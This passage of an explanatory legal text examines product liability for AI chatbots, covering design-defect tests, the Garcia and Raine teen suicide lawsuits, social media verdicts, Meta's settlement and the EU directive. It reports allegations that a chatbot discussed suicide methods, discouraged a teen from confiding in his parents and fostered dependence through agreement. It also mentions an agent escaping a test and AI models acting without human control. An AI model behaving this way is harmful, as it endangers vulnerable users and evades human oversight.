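Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and 40 people a year are seriously injured because it misses a dangerous combination of drugs. Each injury costs $500,000 on average, and each useful answer is worth $1 to the person who gets it. The developer had two alternatives.

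| Design | Serious injuries a year | Running cost | Useful answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | None | None |
| Checks each answer against a list of drug interactions | 10 | $4 million | 2 million |
| Refuses all questions about medicines | 2 | None | 200 million |

The check prevents $15 million of injuries and costs $6 million, counting the lost answers, so the original design is defective. Refusing everything prevents $19 million of injuries, but the lost answers are worth $200 million. Even if each answer were worth only ten cents, refusing everything would cost slightly more than it saved. The design with the check still injures ten people a year, but it passes the test unless someone can point to a better design.

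Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. In 1994 the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. For example, jurors don't need an engineer to explain that a car should not explode while idling at a traffic light. They might also expect a chatbot to mention that two common medicines are dangerous together, but they probably have no settled expectation of how it should behave in the fourth hour of a conversation.

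California lets claimants use either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its courts have required the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. This resembles the rule in the Bulgarian tax agency case. Many other states instead require the claimant to prove that a better design existed.

Chatbots suit the comparison in one respect, because a developer can run two versions on the same 10,000 conversations and count the dangerous answers from each without specifying safety as a whole. A claimant needs access to the developer's systems to run the same test, and American courts can order that access before trial.

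### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the technology.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service, to which product liability does not apply, and that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims proceed.

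Conway separated the app's design from the ideas it conveyed. Courts generally don't allow product liability claims over words and ideas, such as the content of a book, because they don't treat them as products. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims based on design defects like these. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a court treated Lyft's app as a product because a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's design for distracting the driver.

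Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She also held that the defendants had a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it.

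At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling established only that such a case could go ahead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as extending the reasoning of the social media cases to AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, doubts that early wins like this predict the final result. He thinks they may give claimants false hope, though he also thinks lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

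In January 2026, before any jury had heard the case, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Several other families with similar claims also agreed to settle, and the terms were not disclosed. The company had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the company.

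### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Raine and Raine (2025) claim strict liability and negligence, both for the design and for a failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that its features made him dependent on it, including its memory of what he had confided, its imitation of empathy and its tendency to agree with him. They say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nothing in the system stopped the conversations.

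The parents' alternative design uses technology that OpenAI already had. ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted material, and the parents say the company chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the alternative was technically impossible. It can still argue that the alternative would be less useful, because cutting off someone in distress might leave that person with nobody to talk to.

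Having a person review such conversations would avoid that problem, and a jury could weigh the cost. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. At $60,000 a year each, the staff would cost $300 million a year, and strangers would be reading very private conversations. Software could reduce the number of reviews by passing on only the most worrying cases, but it would miss some of them.

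OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed misuse, since its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The risk factors are a serious argument against causation. The argument about the terms is weaker, because manufacturers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse, and any company with teenage customers can foresee that some will ignore its terms.

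On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. American courts usually do not let claimants use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, because this could discourage companies from making improvements. California allows it in strict liability cases, so the Raines' lawyers may be able to present the controls as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

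After a hearing in January 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated the Raine case with similar cases, twelve in all according to the National Law Review. In July, lawyers told the judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. By December, there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In these cases OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, as Character Technologies argued about its own chatbot. No verdict or settlement has been reported in the Raine case.

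Like the FTC in its case against Facebook, state governments have chosen a claim that is easier to prove than bad design. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for saying without basis that its products were safe. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

### The social media verdicts and Meta's settlement

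Juries have already decided design cases against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used their apps compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm.

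The companies asked for a new trial, citing Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. She held that Section 230 does not address the companies' own design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that both companies still planned to appeal. Because the verdict was for negligence, it did not settle whether a platform's features count as products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* urges California's courts to hold that they do.

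The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating consumer protection law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). An award of $6 million is small for Meta, but thousands of similar cases are pending, and 3,000 such awards would total $18 billion.

In August, days into another trial, Meta settled with more than fifty attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the amount at up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and private claims continue.

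Many of the terms are precise enough to test. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also respond within six hours to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An inspector could check the time limit and the overnight block with a test account, and the response times from Meta's logs. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, a federal judge made the agreement a court judgment on 26 August, so the states can return to court if Meta breaks it. Judge Tjoflat's objection to the LabMD order would not apply to terms like these.

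The settlement leaves out some features that critics blame, such as endless feeds. An independent auditor will have access to raw data and staff, which is much more than PwC examined at Facebook, but the public will probably not see the auditor's reports. A company can also comply fully with a two-hour limit that makes no difference to teenagers' health. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted Meta to be required to show a measured fall in harm as well.

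Private settlements usually provide even less legal guidance. In May the social media companies settled for undisclosed amounts with a Kentucky school district whose case was meant to be a test for about 1,200 others. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's settlement applied only to that district. The other districts learned nothing about what the law required. Meta's August settlement sets no legal standard either, but it could help later claimants, because once Meta has a default time limit, a rival will find it hard to argue to a jury that one is unworkable.

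### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces the 1985 rules and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, so European claimants will not have to argue over whether a program is a product. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. A manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when a defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of personal files. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

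Suppose a woman in Lyon claims that a chatbot released in January 2027 caused her psychological injury. She must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of similar complaints. The order must be proportionate, and the judge must protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer does not comply, or if the product did not meet a binding safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.

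The developer might instead disclose everything and leave her with millions of log entries that no expert can interpret. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit that defence.

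The directive still distinguishes design from content, and its preamble excludes information as such, including the content of media files and e-books. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its advice on using grated horseradish had injured a reader. A developer could compare its chatbot's answers to that advice. The comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot generates each answer for one user and its developer can change how it does so, but no court has yet ruled on it.

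Businesses cannot claim under the directive, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it never put on the market. If an agent escapes from a test and damages another company's systems, that company therefore has to rely on national law, where it usually has to prove fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and by presuming, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament have renewed the call for liability rules since the summer's incidents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

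### Causation, speech and damage too large to pay for

A claimant can prove that a design was bad and still lose on causation. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users would have had a mental health crisis anyway, and a design flaw raises the number to 130. The flaw caused 30 crises, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only 30 in 130, or 23 per cent. On those figures alone, no individual could show that the flaw more likely than not caused their crisis, and the developer would pay nothing for the 30. Conversation records can help because they may show what the chatbot wrote just before someone acted. The "substantial factor" test that the jury applied in K.G.M.'s case also accepts that a harm can have several causes.

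The problem is harder when the user harms someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a state court is hearing the claim over her death and a federal court the claim over his, and that the federal judge refused in April to wait for the state court. Two juries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same conversations.

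Free speech may be a greater obstacle to lawsuits over chatbots than it has been to those over social media. The Los Angeles jurors could set content aside because other people had posted it, and consider only features such as endless feeds. Many of the alleged defects in chatbots show only in what the chatbots write. A tendency to agree with everything the user says is a design choice because it results from training, but a lawyer can demonstrate it only by reading out the answers. If a higher court decides that those answers are protected speech, claimants may be able to sue only over features such as age checks and parental controls.

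Liability also loses its deterrent effect when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with assets of $300 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $3 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $3 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $300 million a year. It would save money by not spending $1 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage worth three times its cost. Compensation also can't undo any deaths the disaster causes.

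This is the best argument for duties that apply before release, such as those in the EU's AI Act. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, goes further and proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors do to practise. She argued this partly because lawsuits against technology companies had rarely succeeded, but the 2026 verdicts have weakened that point.

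A court can also act before a disaster by issuing an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined in November, asks a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups cite the attack on Hugging Face and reports of thousands of other incidents in which AI models acted without human control. This injunction, like the one California is seeking against OpenAI, would have to name particular measures. The judge would have to choose them without guidance from a completed trial over such an incident.
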